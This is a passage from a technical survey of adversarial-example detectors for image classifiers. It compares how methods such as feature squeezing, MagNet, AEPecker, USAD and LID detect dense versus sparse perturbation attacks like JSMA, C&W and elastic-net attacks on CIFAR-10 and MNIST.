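| C&W L-infinity | Fixed in advance | 98.1%, 100% |
| C&W L2 | Fixed in advance | 100%, 100% |

Monteiro and colleagues compare their own detector with feature squeezing, for which they cite detection rates of 88.5% on JSMA and 20.8% on FGSM. Both figures match the original feature squeezing paper, although the first is the better of its two JSMA results. Here the detector did worse on the dense attack, FGSM, than on the sparse one, JSMA. This weakness does not extend to all dense attacks, since feature squeezing caught every C&W L2 example in the test.

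Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM escape detection because their perturbations are larger, but that can't be the full explanation, because BIM's perturbations were smaller than those of C&W L-infinity, both in L2 length (0.37 against 0.45) and in the largest single change (0.008 against 0.012). The three lowest detection rates in the table all belong to the untargeted attacks, which succeed if they produce any wrong class. A targeted attack that must turn a ship into a frog may produce a wrong label that a little smoothing changes, while an untargeted attack that turns a cat into a dog can get well inside the wrong class with the same effort. The wrong label then survives the simplification, both predictions agree, and the detector misses the attack. This is only a guess, but it would mean that the difference between the FGSM and JSMA results in this test comes partly from comparing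 an untargeted attack with a targeted one.

The size of the median window had a much larger effect on JSMA. Used alone, the 2 by 2 median caught 83.7% and 88.5% of the two JSMA sets, but the 3 by 3 median caught only 4.1% and 7.7%. This seems odd because a larger window should remove isolated pixels more thoroughly. If JSMA's altered pixels were scattered at random over 7.9% of the image, a 3 by 3 window would contain five or more of them only about three times in 10,000.

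The likely reason is that the larger filter also disturbs clean images, so the threshold has to rise from 1.13 to 1.94 to keep false alarms below 5%. JSMA's examples, with their average confidence of 43%, can hardly reach a score that high. For example, if the classifier gives the target class 43% and the correct class 40%, and smoothing restores the correct class with full confidence, the score is only 0.43 + 0.60 + 0.17 = 1.20, which is above the lower threshold but far below the higher one. Other results fit this explanation. With the 3 by 3 filter, the detector also misses nearly all DeepFool examples (3.8% detected), which have a confidence of 73%, but it still catches most C&W L0 examples (75.0% and 92.9%), which are sparse but have a confidence of 98%. JSMA's low confidence therefore probably makes it harder for this detector to catch, although it may make JSMA easier for a supervised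 detector to notice.

On MNIST, feature squeezing caught all the successful JSMA examples by combining 1-bit depth with a 2 by 2 median filter. Reducing images to 1-bit depth alone also caught them all, although it often failed to restore the correct label. It raised the share of JSMA images classified correctly from 27% to 50% when the target was the next class, and from 40% to 49% when the target was the least likely class. Clean digits are already almost black and white, so squeezing barely changes their predictions, and a detection threshold of 0.0005 was enough. With a threshold that low, squeezing can expose an attack by changing the prediction slightly, even if the label stays wrong.

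Xu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on MNIST, a version of C&W L2 designed to keep the detector's score low. With no limit on the changes, it succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted as success. Limiting the change to each pixel to 0.3 reduced the success rate to 1%. But JSMA and C&W L0 both change MNIST pixels by about 1.0, so this limit excludes sparse attacks. The experiment does not show how the detector would do against an adaptive attacker who changes a few pixels heavily.

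### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

MagNet, a defence that Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published in 2017, learns to simplify images by training on clean ones instead of using a fixed filter. Its main component is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Training minimises the squared difference between clean images and their reconstructions, so the network rebuilds clean images well and should rebuild unusual ones badly.

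The defence has two stages, a detector and a reformer. The detector rejects an image if it differs too much from its reconstruction. In some versions it also rejects an image if the classifier's probabilities for the image and its reconstruction differ too much, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the image passes, the reformer gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original. The detector is meant to catch large perturbations, and the reformer is meant to remove small ones through the reconstruction.

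Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested this defence with the elastic-net attack, which minimises

c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁.

With β = 0, this is the C&W L2 attack. Unlike the squared term, the L1 term penalises small changes at the same rate per unit as large ones. After each step of the search, the algorithm resets every value that has moved by β or less to its original and moves the others back by β. With β = 0.1, changes of 0.04, −0.08 and 0.35 become 0, 0 and 0.25. Raising β therefore moves the attack gradually from dense towards sparse, which is close to the experiment missing from the cross-attack studies.

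Lu and colleagues made the adversarial examples on an undefended classifier, without using any knowledge of MagNet, from 1,000 images in each dataset. An attack succeeded if the image passed the detector and the classifier still mislabelled the reconstruction. The table gives the highest success rate over a range of confidence settings κ. The strengthened versions of MagNet have 256 filters per autoencoder layer instead of three. On MNIST, they also have two additional detectors that compare probabilities.

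| β | MNIST, default | MNIST, strengthened | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (C&W L2) | 10% | – | 52% | – |
| 0.001 | 46.2% | 1.9% | 69.2% | 55.6% |
| 0.01 | 87.8% | 39.5% | 74.5% | 72.0% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 60.0% | 77.0% | 86.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.2% | 65.1% | 78.6% | 91.5% |

Success rises with β in every column. A different rule for choosing the final example raised the best result on default CIFAR-10 slightly, to 79.8%. The attacks did best at moderate confidence, with κ around 15. Lu and colleagues explain that the reformer easily corrects less confident examples and the detector rejects more confident ones because they are far enough from clean images, so examples in between can get past both.

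These results are the clearest sign so far that a defence can weaken as an attack becomes sparser, even when the defence was not trained on attacks. They call for caution for three reasons. The success rates are for the whole defence, so the reformer may account for part of the failure. Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and could not reproduce the defence's published performance. β also changed the size of the perturbation, not only its sparsity. On default CIFAR-10, the average L2 length rose from 0.13 for C&W to 0.68 at β = 0.1.

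There is also evidence that MagNet detects even sparser attacks. Xu and colleagues ran its detector, without the reformer, on their own MNIST examples and caught 95.6% of the successful ones, while flagging only 0.4% of clean images. Based on the attacks' success rates, about 37% of those successful examples came from JSMA or C&W L0. Even if every example MagNet missed was sparse, it caught about 88% of the sparse ones. JSMA and C&W L0 change individual MNIST pixels by about 1.0, which an autoencoder trained on clean digits would reproduce poorly. The elastic-net attack shrinks its changes at every step, so it may be sparse enough to get past the reformer without producing errors large enough for the detector to flag.

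The detectors that Lu and colleagues tested add up the reconstruction error over the whole image, as the sum-of-squares test does. They also retrained the autoencoders to minimise absolute instead of squared error, but the elastic-net attack still evaded detection. They did not try a detector that uses the largest error at any single pixel. This would correspond to the maximum test and, according to the statistical theory, should respond better to a few isolated changes.

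### Comparing a classifier with its attention

*Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises* (Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues, 2017) proposed a detector that compares the classifier's prediction with the pixels that most influenced it. A second network produces an attention mask, which is a map of those pixels. It learns to do this by replacing pixels with noise and measuring how much the classifier's loss rises. A third network then predicts the image's class from the mask alone. If that prediction differs from the classifier's, the detector flags the image.

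The idea depends on attacks changing masks less than labels. On CIFAR-10, the mask kept its original class for 86.3% of FGSM examples, 87.8% of JSMA examples and 99.7% of C&W examples. The detector caught 87.8% of FGSM examples, 96.0% of JSMA examples and 86.0% of C&W examples, so JSMA, the sparse attack, was the easiest to detect.

However, it also flagged 38.6% of clean images, which would make it useless in practice. The network that predicts a class from the masks was right only 60% of the time on clean images, and each of its mistakes tends to cause a false alarm. Those mistakes also inflate the detection rates. For example, a network that guessed at random among the ten classes would disagree with the classifier on 90% of images, whether attacked or clean.

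The high rate on JSMA may have little to do with sparsity. Suppose an attack does not change the mask and targets a random wrong class. The detector then misses it only when the mask network is wrong and picks the same class, which would happen about 0.40/9, or 4.4%, of the time. The expected detection rate is therefore 95.6%, almost exactly what Nguyen and colleagues measured for JSMA. If C&W targeted the nearest wrong class, that class would more often be the one the mask network confuses with the right answer, and the detection rate would be lower. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how they chose the targets, so this explanation is a guess. When they attacked a different network and passed the examples to this one, the detector caught 85.3% of JSMA examples and 91.7% of C&W examples, reversing the order.

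They also report perfect results on all three attacks after removing the images whose clean masks the third network misclassified. A developer can't filter images this way once the detector is deployed, because it requires the correct label of each image.

### Looking for noise with text prompts

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent detector, A4D, which doesn't use the protected classifier. It is built on CLIP, a model that turns images and pieces of text into vectors so that matching pairs end up close together. A4D measures the cosine similarity between an image and ten phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It standardises the ten similarities using 200 clean images and finds the direction in which those clean images vary most. It then scores each new image separately by its position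 along that direction.

Krakover and colleagues tested A4D on seven attacks: FGSM, PGD, BIM, C&W, DeepFool, the random-search attack Square, and AutoAttack, which combines several others. None of them limits the number of changed pixels, so how A4D would do on JSMA is unknown. A4D is already weaker against some dense attacks. Across four classifiers on small ImageNet photographs, its AUC was 94% to 100% on FGSM and PGD but 63% to 86% on C&W and DeepFool. The perturbations of C&W and DeepFool follow the edges in the image, while those of the other attacks look more like random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to.

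JSMA's isolated bright pixels look like salt-and-pepper noise, but CLIP may still miss them because it is hard to predict which prompts will work. "An image with noise" worked well, while "A noisy image" gave almost no separation. Krakover and colleagues chose the prompts by hand based on their performance on validation images, so known attacks influenced this detector too.

Comparing A4D with the Mahalanobis detector shows how a design without a source attack can avoid the problems of tuning to one. The Mahalanobis detector was tested once with settings tuned for each attack and once with the same settings for all attacks. The two versions score the same on FGSM, so the shared settings probably came from that attack. On a 34-layer ResNet, using shared settings lowered the AUC on two other dense attacks, from 91.5% to 13.1% on PGD and from 71.0% to 38.6% on C&W, so the detector did worse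 than chance on both. A4D scored 98.0% on PGD and 86.3% on C&W. With another classifier, ConvNeXt-Tiny, the shared settings did not lower the Mahalanobis detector's AUC on PGD, so its performance remains as erratic in 2026 as it was in the earlier studies.

### Testing batches instead of single images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images, usually 10 to 50, comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean images. It tests the batch as a whole and doesn't identify which images are suspicious.

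The test combines two statistics, both computed from the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer. One of them, variance discrepancy, is the squared difference between the spread of the reference set and the spread of the batch. A set's spread is one minus the average similarity between different images in it. The similarity of two images is exp(−d²/b²), where d is the distance between their activations and b is a constant. If the average similarity is 0.30 in the reference set and 0.45 in the batch, the spreads are 0.70 and 0.55, and the variance discrepancy is (0.70 − 0.55)² = 0.0225.

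The other statistic measures how stable the activations are under noise. USAD makes 200 copies of each image with faint random noise, about one brightness step in size, and records how the activations vary across the copies. Attacked images often lie near a decision boundary, so their activations should vary differently from those of clean images. The statistic compares this variation between the batch and the reference set.

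To set the threshold, USAD pools the two sets, reshuffles them 100 times and recomputes the combined statistic each time. It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones, which limits false alarms on clean batches to about 5%. An ordinary change in the incoming images can trigger an alarm as well as an attack can.

On CIFAR-10, USAD flagged every batch of ten PGD images with changes of up to 4/255, while an earlier batch test flagged 29%. It also flagged nearly all batches of 50 images made by dense L2 attacks once the maximum L2 perturbation reached 64/255 (about 0.25), slightly less than the C&W L2 perturbations of Xu and colleagues. Against an adaptive attacker, it still flagged 82% of batches of ten and all batches of 30.

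Neither statistic depends directly on how many pixels changed, so USAD has no built-in bias toward dense attacks. Zhou and colleagues also tested it on sparse attacks, including Sparse-PGD, which limits the number of altered pixels, and attacks with an L1 limit. Each statistic can still detect some attacks better than others. On a vision transformer, variance discrepancy alone flagged only 64% of batches of FGSM images at the largest perturbation budget, fewer than at most smaller budgets, while the stability statistic flagged them all. A single statistic can therefore miss some batches from a strong dense attack for reasons unrelated to training.

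USAD's results can't be compared directly with detection rates for single images, because USAD tests images in batches, and combining images makes a weak signal easier to detect. Suppose an attack raises some score by one standard deviation. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects 26% of the attacked images one at a time, but about 94% of batches if it averages the score over ten attacked images. The advantage shrinks when the batch also contains clean images. USAD detected every batch of ten PGD images, but only 35% of batches that mixed ten PGD images with 40 clean ones.

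## Detectors designed for sparse changes and training on several attacks

If a detector misses JSMA because it was trained only on dense attacks, a developer could build one that looks for isolated, large changes, as Zuo and colleagues did with AEPecker. The developer could also add sparse attacks to the training set.

### How AEPecker repairs an image

AEPecker first makes a repaired copy of the image. It stretches the image's values to the full range from 0 to 1 and marks suspicious values in each colour channel separately. A value is suspicious if it is below a lower threshold α, or if it is above an upper threshold β and at least one of the pixel's other two colours is 0.7 or less. The condition on the other colours avoids marking pixels that are bright in all three, such as those in a patch of sky.

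In an example from Zuo and colleagues, an attack changes a pixel's red, green and blue values from 0.32, 0.56 and 0.62 to 0.33, 0.55 and 0.96. With β = 0.8, AEPecker marks the blue value. It would not mark the same blue value in a pale pixel with red and green values of 0.85 and 0.80.

AEPecker then unmarks any connected group of marked values above a set size. Zuo and colleagues cite a recommended range of three to ten pixels for this limit. A shadow or a dark coat easily forms a larger group, whereas the pixels altered by a sparse attack are usually scattered. Finally, AEPecker fills in each value that is still marked from its surroundings, using inpainting, a technique for repairing damaged photographs.

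The repaired copy can also serve as a defence, because the classifier may label it correctly. Zuo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 examples of each attack, all of which had fooled the classifier, so accuracy before processing was 0%. The table gives the accuracy after each kind of processing, using the best setting where they tried several.

| Processing | JSMA | C&W L0 |
|---|---|---|
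| Inpainting | 96.1% | 87.3% |
| Median filter | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| SVD compression | 27.4% | 44.5% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 27.1% | 56.6% |

SVD compression writes each colour channel as a sum of simple patterns and drops the weakest. Changing one pixel by 0.8 adds a pattern of strength 0.8, which is often strong enough to survive. Random-looking dense noise with an L2 norm of 0.29, the average for C&W L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, consists of many patterns, none stronger than about 0.06. A filter that works well on dense noise can therefore leave a sparse attack almost intact.

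The advantage of inpainting over the median filter depends on the thresholds. Across nine settings, accuracy on JSMA ranged from 63.2% to 96.1%. The best setting for JSMA was α = 0, which turns off the search for dark values. JSMA with θ = 1 only raises values, so searching for dark ones can only damage genuine detail. C&W L0 can move values in either direction, and accuracy on it was 5 to 10 points lower with α = 0 than with α = 0.1. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect could choose α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, which gave 91.2% on JSMA and 86.2% on C&W L0. Inpainting also lowered accuracy on one set of clean images from 100% to 95.6%.

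### Comparing the image before and after

To decide whether an image is adversarial, AEPecker passes the original and the repaired copy through a Siamese network, which consists of two identical small networks with the same weights. Each produces ten numbers, and AEPecker flags the image if the Euclidean distance D between the two outputs exceeds a threshold. Training minimises

(1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½ max(0, m − D)²,

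where Y is 0 for a clean image and 1 for an attacked one, and m is a margin. If m = 1, a distance of 0.2 costs 0.02 for a clean image and 0.32 for an attacked one. The network therefore learns to give similar outputs for a clean image and its copy, and different outputs for an attacked image and its copy.

AEPecker is thus a supervised detector, although its first stage follows fixed rules. For each attack, Zuo and colleagues trained it on 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images and tested it on 1,000 of each. The table gives detection rates, with false positive rates in brackets where the paper reports them.

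| Trained on | Tested on | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | JSMA | 99.7% (0.0%) | 99.7% (0.1%) |
| C&W L0 | C&W L0 | 97.1% (5.5%) | 99.5% (0.7%) |
| JSMA | C&W L0 | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| C&W L0 | JSMA | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| Both | JSMA | 99.5% (2.0%) | 99.3% (0.4%) |
| Both | C&W L0 | 98.4% (2.0%) | 99.1% (0.4%) |

Detectors seem to transfer very well between the two sparse attacks, even though each attack targeted a different classifier. On MNIST, training on the other attack lowered the detection rate by 3.2 percentage points for C&W L0 and 4.3 for JSMA. On CIFAR-10, the detector trained on JSMA caught more C&W L0 examples than the one trained on C&W L0. But without false positive rates for the transfer tests, we can't tell whether it separated the images better or just flagged more of them.

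Zuo and colleagues compare the version of AEPecker trained on both attacks with feature squeezing and NIC, a 2019 detector that learns normal activation patterns from clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, NIC caught 94.0% of JSMA examples and 98.0% of C&W L0 examples, with a false positive rate of 3.8%. AEPecker did better on all three measures. On MNIST, NIC caught every example of both attacks but wrongly flagged 3.7% of clean images, compared with 0.4% for AEPecker. AEPecker had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on 10,000 examples of each test attack, while NIC and feature squeezing don't train on attacks.

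Another experiment casts doubt on the role of inpainting. When Zuo and colleagues replaced it with bit-depth reduction, which hardly undoes either attack, the detector still caught 99.6% of JSMA examples and 99.4% of C&W L0 examples, with a false positive rate of 2.1%. They conclude that the Siamese design works even with a weak first stage. But JSMA with θ = 1 sets values to exactly 1.0, which rounding leaves unchanged, so the original and rounded images differ only by small rounding errors elsewhere. The network may have learned to recognise isolated bright values and, when they are present, to exaggerate the rounding errors. If so, AEPecker works much like an ordinary supervised detector and could fail on unfamiliar attacks in the same way. Testing a single network on only the original image would help settle this, but Zuo and colleagues do not report such a test.

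Zuo and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, who runs each intermediate image through the inpainting step and searches again if the repaired copy no longer fools the classifier. The attacker succeeded on 7 of 100 images. One reason for the low success rate is that about 90% of the pixels altered by the ordinary attack ended up with extreme values, and attempts to keep that share below 80% succeeded only 5% of the time. However, the attacker did not optimise directly against the Siamese network, and they leave such attacks to future work.

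The two test attacks date from 2015 and 2016, both datasets contain small images, and the paper tests no dense attack. AEPecker's first stage is unlikely to help against dense attacks, because C&W L2 typically changes a CIFAR-10 value by only about 0.005. Few values therefore cross a threshold, and inpainting leaves the rest unchanged. A developer could run AEPecker alongside a detector for dense attacks and flag an image if either detector does. The combined false positive rate would be at most the sum of the detectors' rates, for example 7% if AEPecker wrongly flags 2% of clean images and the other detector flags 5%.

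### What a mixed training set can gain and lose

The statistical model described earlier can be used to roughly estimate the effect of training one detector on both kinds of attack. If a developer fits a single template to equal numbers of examples with the dense shift and the sparse shift, the template points halfway between the two and has an overlap of 0.72 with each. For shifts of length 10, it detects both almost every time, so in this model training on the mixture removes the transfer loss with almost no drop in the detection rate for either attack.

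Using one template for two attacks lowers detection when the shifts are weak. At a length of 2.5, a matching template detects 80% of the shifts, but the halfway template detects only 56%. Two separate templates, each with a 2.5% false alarm rate, detect about 71%. The gap between shared and separate templates grows with the number of attacks. With nine shifts at right angles to one another, each of length 5, a single shared template detects each about half the time, while nine separate templates with a combined false alarm rate of 5% detect each about 99% of the time. Mixed training should therefore work best for a detector that can learn a separate rule for each attack.

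AEPecker's results with mixed training are encouraging. On CIFAR-10, training on both JSMA and C&W L0 instead of only one lowered its detection rate by 0.2 points for JSMA and raised it by 1.3 points for C&W L0. Its false positive rate was 2.0%, between the 0.0% and 5.5% of the versions trained on one attack each. But both attacks are sparse, and detectors trained on one already transferred well to the other.

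In *MetaAdvDet*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained detectors on nine dense and sparse attacks, including FGSM, PGD, C&W L2 and JSMA, and tested them on five others, including DeepFool and EAD. Before each test, they adjusted the detector using one or five examples of the new attack and as many clean images. They compared a baseline, a small convolutional network trained on all nine attacks together, with meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that can adapt to a new attack from few examples. In meta-learning, a copy of the network takes a few training steps on a handful of images from one attack, and the errors it still makes on further images from that attack determine how the original network changes. This process is repeated over thousands of small tasks.

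The scores are F1 for recognising clean images. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images labelled clean that are actually clean) and recall (the share of clean images labelled clean).

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 1 example | CIFAR-10, 5 examples | MNIST, 1 example | MNIST, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, all training images | 0.495 | 0.639 | 0.812 | 0.852 |
| Plain network, balanced classes | 0.536 | 0.643 | 0.797 | 0.808 |
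| Meta-learning | 0.685 | 0.791 | 0.987 | 0.993 |

If half the CIFAR-10 test images are clean, as seems to be the case, a detector that calls every image clean has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667. The plain network scored lower than that even after training on nine attacks and receiving five examples of the new one. Meta-learning with one example scored barely higher. Training on a wide range of attacks therefore doesn't guarantee a general detector.

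The table also shows that clean images become a small minority in mixtures, because each additional attack adds tens of thousands of attacked images but no clean ones. Discarding attacked images to restore the balance helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but hurt on MNIST. The study can't show what JSMA contributed, because JSMA was in every training set and never among the unfamiliar test attacks.

Moayeri and Feizi (2021) measured the benefit of a mixture of attacks more directly in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*. Their detector, SimCat, uses a network that has learned to represent photographs without labels. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and logistic regression on these separates clean images from attacked ones. They used eight attacks on ImageNet photographs, three of which limit the L2 or L-infinity norm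 of the pixel changes. The others shift pixels, change colours, alter the data used in JPEG compression or limit how different the image looks.

Training on several attacks helped SimCat detect unseen attacks more than extra examples of a single attack did. When Moayeri and Feizi trained it on 100 examples of one attack, its average accuracy on the other attacks was 64.7%. When they trained it on five examples of every attack except the test attack, only 35 attacked images in total, the average was 66.5%. With 20 examples of each, it reached 71.1%.

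C&W L2 was the exception. When it was left out of training, accuracy was 51.5% with five examples of each of the other attacks and 51.1% with 20, barely above chance. Training on several attacks can therefore miss a dense L2 attack even when they include another one, in this case PGD. The C&W images came from a separate set of photographs, and the other attacks used large perturbations, so the C&W perturbations may have been too small for the detector to pick up.

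Moayeri and Feizi also added adaptive attacks to the training set. SimCat then caught 72% of the images attacked with an adaptive L2 attack, up from 39%, and its ordinary accuracy barely changed (from 73.2% to 73.6%). So a larger training set doesn't necessarily make a detector worse on the attacks it already handles.

Neither study trains a detector on dense attacks, adds JSMA and measures the difference. More recent work does not answer the question either. *AED-PADA* (2024) compares detectors trained on one attack with versions trained on several, but all seven of its unseen test attacks are dense or nearly so. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 99.80% on other gradient-based attacks after training on FGSM alone, but most of those attacks are FGSM variants and none limits the number of changed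 pixels. Even among these attacks, the detector's F1 score, averaged over clean and attacked images, fell to 84.39% on TIPIM.

Adding JSMA examples to the C&W training examples might have recovered some or all of the 17 points that the Mahalanobis detector lost in tests by Osakabe and colleagues. Ordinary sparse noise would take less computation to produce than JSMA examples, but it was a poor substitute for them in tests by Monteiro and colleagues.

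### An analogy from robust classifiers

Researchers have studied mixtures of dense and sparse perturbations more thoroughly for robust classifiers than for detectors. Developers usually make a classifier robust by adversarial training, in which they attack the training images at every step and train the classifier on the results. These studies are only an analogy for detectors, because a robust classifier has to label attacked images correctly, while a detector has to flag them.

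Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that a trade-off between robustness to different perturbation types is unavoidable in a simple setting. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of features. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with high probability and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

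Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Their sum has a mean of +300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An L-infinity attack that moves every feature by 0.06 reverses the mean of the sum, but it can only reduce x₀ from 1 to 0.94. An attack with an L1 limit of 2 can change x₀ from 1 to −1, but it can't move the sum by more than 2. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists the dense attack but fails against the sparse one, and a classifier that relies on the sum does the reverse.

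Combining the features doesn't help. An input with label +1 after the dense attack follows the same distribution as an input with label −1 after the sparse attack. In both, x₀ is usually +1 and the weak features have a mean of −η, so no classifier can reliably label both inputs correctly. Tramèr and Boneh show that the average error against the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than giving every input the same label.

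A detector in the same setting can avoid this trade-off because it should label both inputs "attacked". It only has to flag inputs where x₀ and the sum have opposite signs. If x₀ matches the label 95% of the time, this rule catches about 95% of inputs under either attack and wrongly flags about 5% of clean ones. The rule fails against an attacker who can make both changes at once, because the result looks like a clean input from the other class.

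Tramèr and Boneh also measured the trade-off on real images from CIFAR-10. Their L-infinity attacks could change each value by up to 4/255. Their L1 attacks could make changes totalling up to 7.8, enough to move about eight values across the whole brightness range. The table gives the share of attacked images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier trained on | L-infinity attacks | L1 attacks |
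|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% |
| The stronger of the two for each image | 65.7% | 62.5% |

The classifier trained on both attacks scored 5.3 points lower against L-infinity attacks and 3.7 points lower against L1 attacks than the classifiers specialised for each. But it scored 46 points higher against L1 attacks than a classifier trained only on L-infinity attacks. A developer who expects both kinds of attack would accept those losses for that gain.

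The trade-off was worse on MNIST. A classifier trained on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks labelled 71.7% of the images correctly under L-infinity attacks, compared with 91.1% for one trained on L-infinity attacks alone. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of the problem to gradient masking, in which training makes the classifier's gradients less useful to the attacks it is trained on. Those attacks then weaken without the classifier becoming more robust.

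The MNIST results also suggest that training on L2 attacks prepares a classifier for sparse changes better than training on L-infinity attacks. Against L1 attacks, the classifier trained on L2 scored 68.0% and the one trained on L-infinity scored 12.1%, while training on L1 gave 78.5%. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, found a similar but smaller difference on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They tested classifiers on 32 attacks, covering five types at several strengths. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks, but higher accuracy against the other four types, including L1.

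Kang and colleagues also found that training on strong elastic attacks, which bend the image, lowered accuracy against every other type of attack. This is a reason to check a detector's performance on the original attacks after any change to its training set.

Training on a mixture of attacks may not find a good solution even when one exists. Tramèr and Boneh trained another CIFAR-10 classifier on L-infinity attacks and on small rotations and shifts, which leave black pixels at the edges of the image. A system that checked for those pixels and passed each image to the appropriate specialised classifier would have an average accuracy of 76.8%. The classifier trained on both attacks reached only 73.0%, so it had not learned this simple rule. A detector trained on dense and sparse attacks could likewise learn a compromise that works less well than two separate rules.

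Separate rules for different attacks work only if the attacks leave different traces, and there is some evidence that they do. With 100 training examples of each of eight attacks, Moayeri and Feizi correctly identified the attack used for 58% of altered images, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

The classifier's own training may affect how different these traces are. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) compared L-infinity, L2 and L1 perturbations computed against an ordinary classifier and against one trained on L-infinity attacks. Against the classifier trained on L-infinity attacks, all three types fell mostly within the same small set of directions, described by 250 vectors. A detector trained on dense attacks against such a classifier might therefore transfer better to sparse ones. This is a conjecture, because the study included neither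 a detector nor JSMA. A developer could test it by repeating a cross-attack experiment with a classifier trained on L-infinity attacks.

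## How attack strength, newer sparse attacks and scoring change the measured gap

Switching from C&W L2 to JSMA changes more than the number of altered pixels. In the CIFAR-10 measurements described earlier, JSMA's perturbations were 17 times as large in L2 norm, and the classifier was 43% confident in the wrong class, compared with 98% for C&W L2. The two attacks may also be run with different goals and fail at different rates. Any of these differences could raise or lower a detector's score on JSMA.

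### Goals and failed attacks

JSMA is targeted in its original form, DeepFool is untargeted, and C&W can be either. Whether an attack is targeted may not matter much on MNIST, where Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, trained two published detectors on an untargeted attack and found that both also caught targeted examples. It may matter more on CIFAR-10, where the three attacks that feature squeezing caught least often were all untargeted.

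Failed attacks can create a gap on their own if they stay in the test set. For example, a detector might flag 95% of the images that fool the classifier and 5% of those that don't. If an attack succeeds 94% of the time, the detection rate is 90%. If it succeeds 70% of the time, as JSMA did in the tests by Cohen and colleagues, the rate is 68%. The rate also depends on what the attack returns when it fails. If it returns the original image, no detector should flag it. If JSMA returns its last attempt, that image may contain as many changes as the cap allows and be easier to detect than a successful one.

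*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, by Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), shows how large this effect can be. They made C&W L2 examples on one CIFAR-10 classifier and passed them to another that had a LID detector. With κ = 0, the detector flagged only 1% of the images. But the second classifier still labelled 96% of them correctly, so nearly all were failed attacks and the 1% is weak evidence against the detector. On MNIST with κ = 40, the classifier labelled only 5% correctly and the detector flagged 36%, so the detector missed most of the successful attacks.

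### Confidence and the LID detector

In their other experiments, Lu and colleagues attacked the protected classifier directly and varied the confidence margin κ. They trained a separate LID detector for each combination of attack and κ and tested it on the same combination, so a low score can't come from an unfamiliar attack. They used C&W L2 and EAD, the sparser elastic-net attack. For EAD, they chose the final example by either the smallest L1 norm or the smallest elastic-net penalty.

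The table gives AUC in per cent on CIFAR-10, with the detection rate in brackets. The last column is for a single detector trained on C&W examples with all five values of κ.

| κ | C&W L2 | EAD, elastic-net rule | EAD, L1 rule | C&W L2, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 (89%) | 82.2 (43%) | 93.9 (65%) | 84.2 (45%) |
| 10 | 93.9 (65%) | 92.3 (60%) | 87.2 (50%) | 83.2 (43%) |
| 20 | 83.2 (43%) | 87.1 (47%) | 84.6 (44%) | 82.2 (43%) |
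| 30 | 82.9 (43%) | 82.9 (44%) | 81.4 (42%) | 82.0 (44%) |
| 40 | 82.9 (40%) | 82.9 (41%) | 83.0 (42%) | 82.1 (42%) |

Raising κ from 0 to 20 lowered the detector's AUC on C&W by 16 points, even though the norm and classifier stayed the same and the training attack matched the test attack. For comparison, in the cross-attack studies, the largest AUC loss from transfer to JSMA was 14 points.

Whether the sparser attack looks harder to detect also depends on κ. At κ = 0, EAD scores 5 to 17 points below C&W, but at κ = 20 it scores 1 to 4 points above. On MNIST, the attacks are within 1.5 points of each other at every κ. Relying on any single figure can also mislead, because the two EAD rules differ by 12 points at κ = 0 even though they differ only in which successful example they keep.

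In Lu and colleagues' tests, mixed training lowered LID's performance by 15 points at κ = 0 and 11 at κ = 10, but by no more than one point at higher values. LID detected high-confidence examples poorly however it was trained, so its performance there had little room to fall. Yang and colleagues found a much larger drop at κ = 0, where LID fell below chance after mixed training. Their training mixture left out κ = 0, while Lu and colleagues' included it, which may explain part of the difference.

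### Varying only the sparsity

A fair test needs dense and sparse versions of the same attack that are otherwise as alike as possible. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) introduces a method that could produce them, although the paper tests attacks and not detectors. The method limits the L1 norm of the perturbation to B and the change to any single value to a cap c. With B = 4 and no cap, an attack can reach the L1 limit by changing only four values. With a cap of 16/255, it must change at least 64 values to reach that limit, and with a cap of 2/255, at least 510.

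Spreading out the changes hardly weakened the attacks. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, a cap of 16/255 lowered the success rate of one L1 attack from 96.0% to 92.7%. It reduced the median largest change by 80% and raised the median effective number of changed values by 146%. This effective number is

S = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²,

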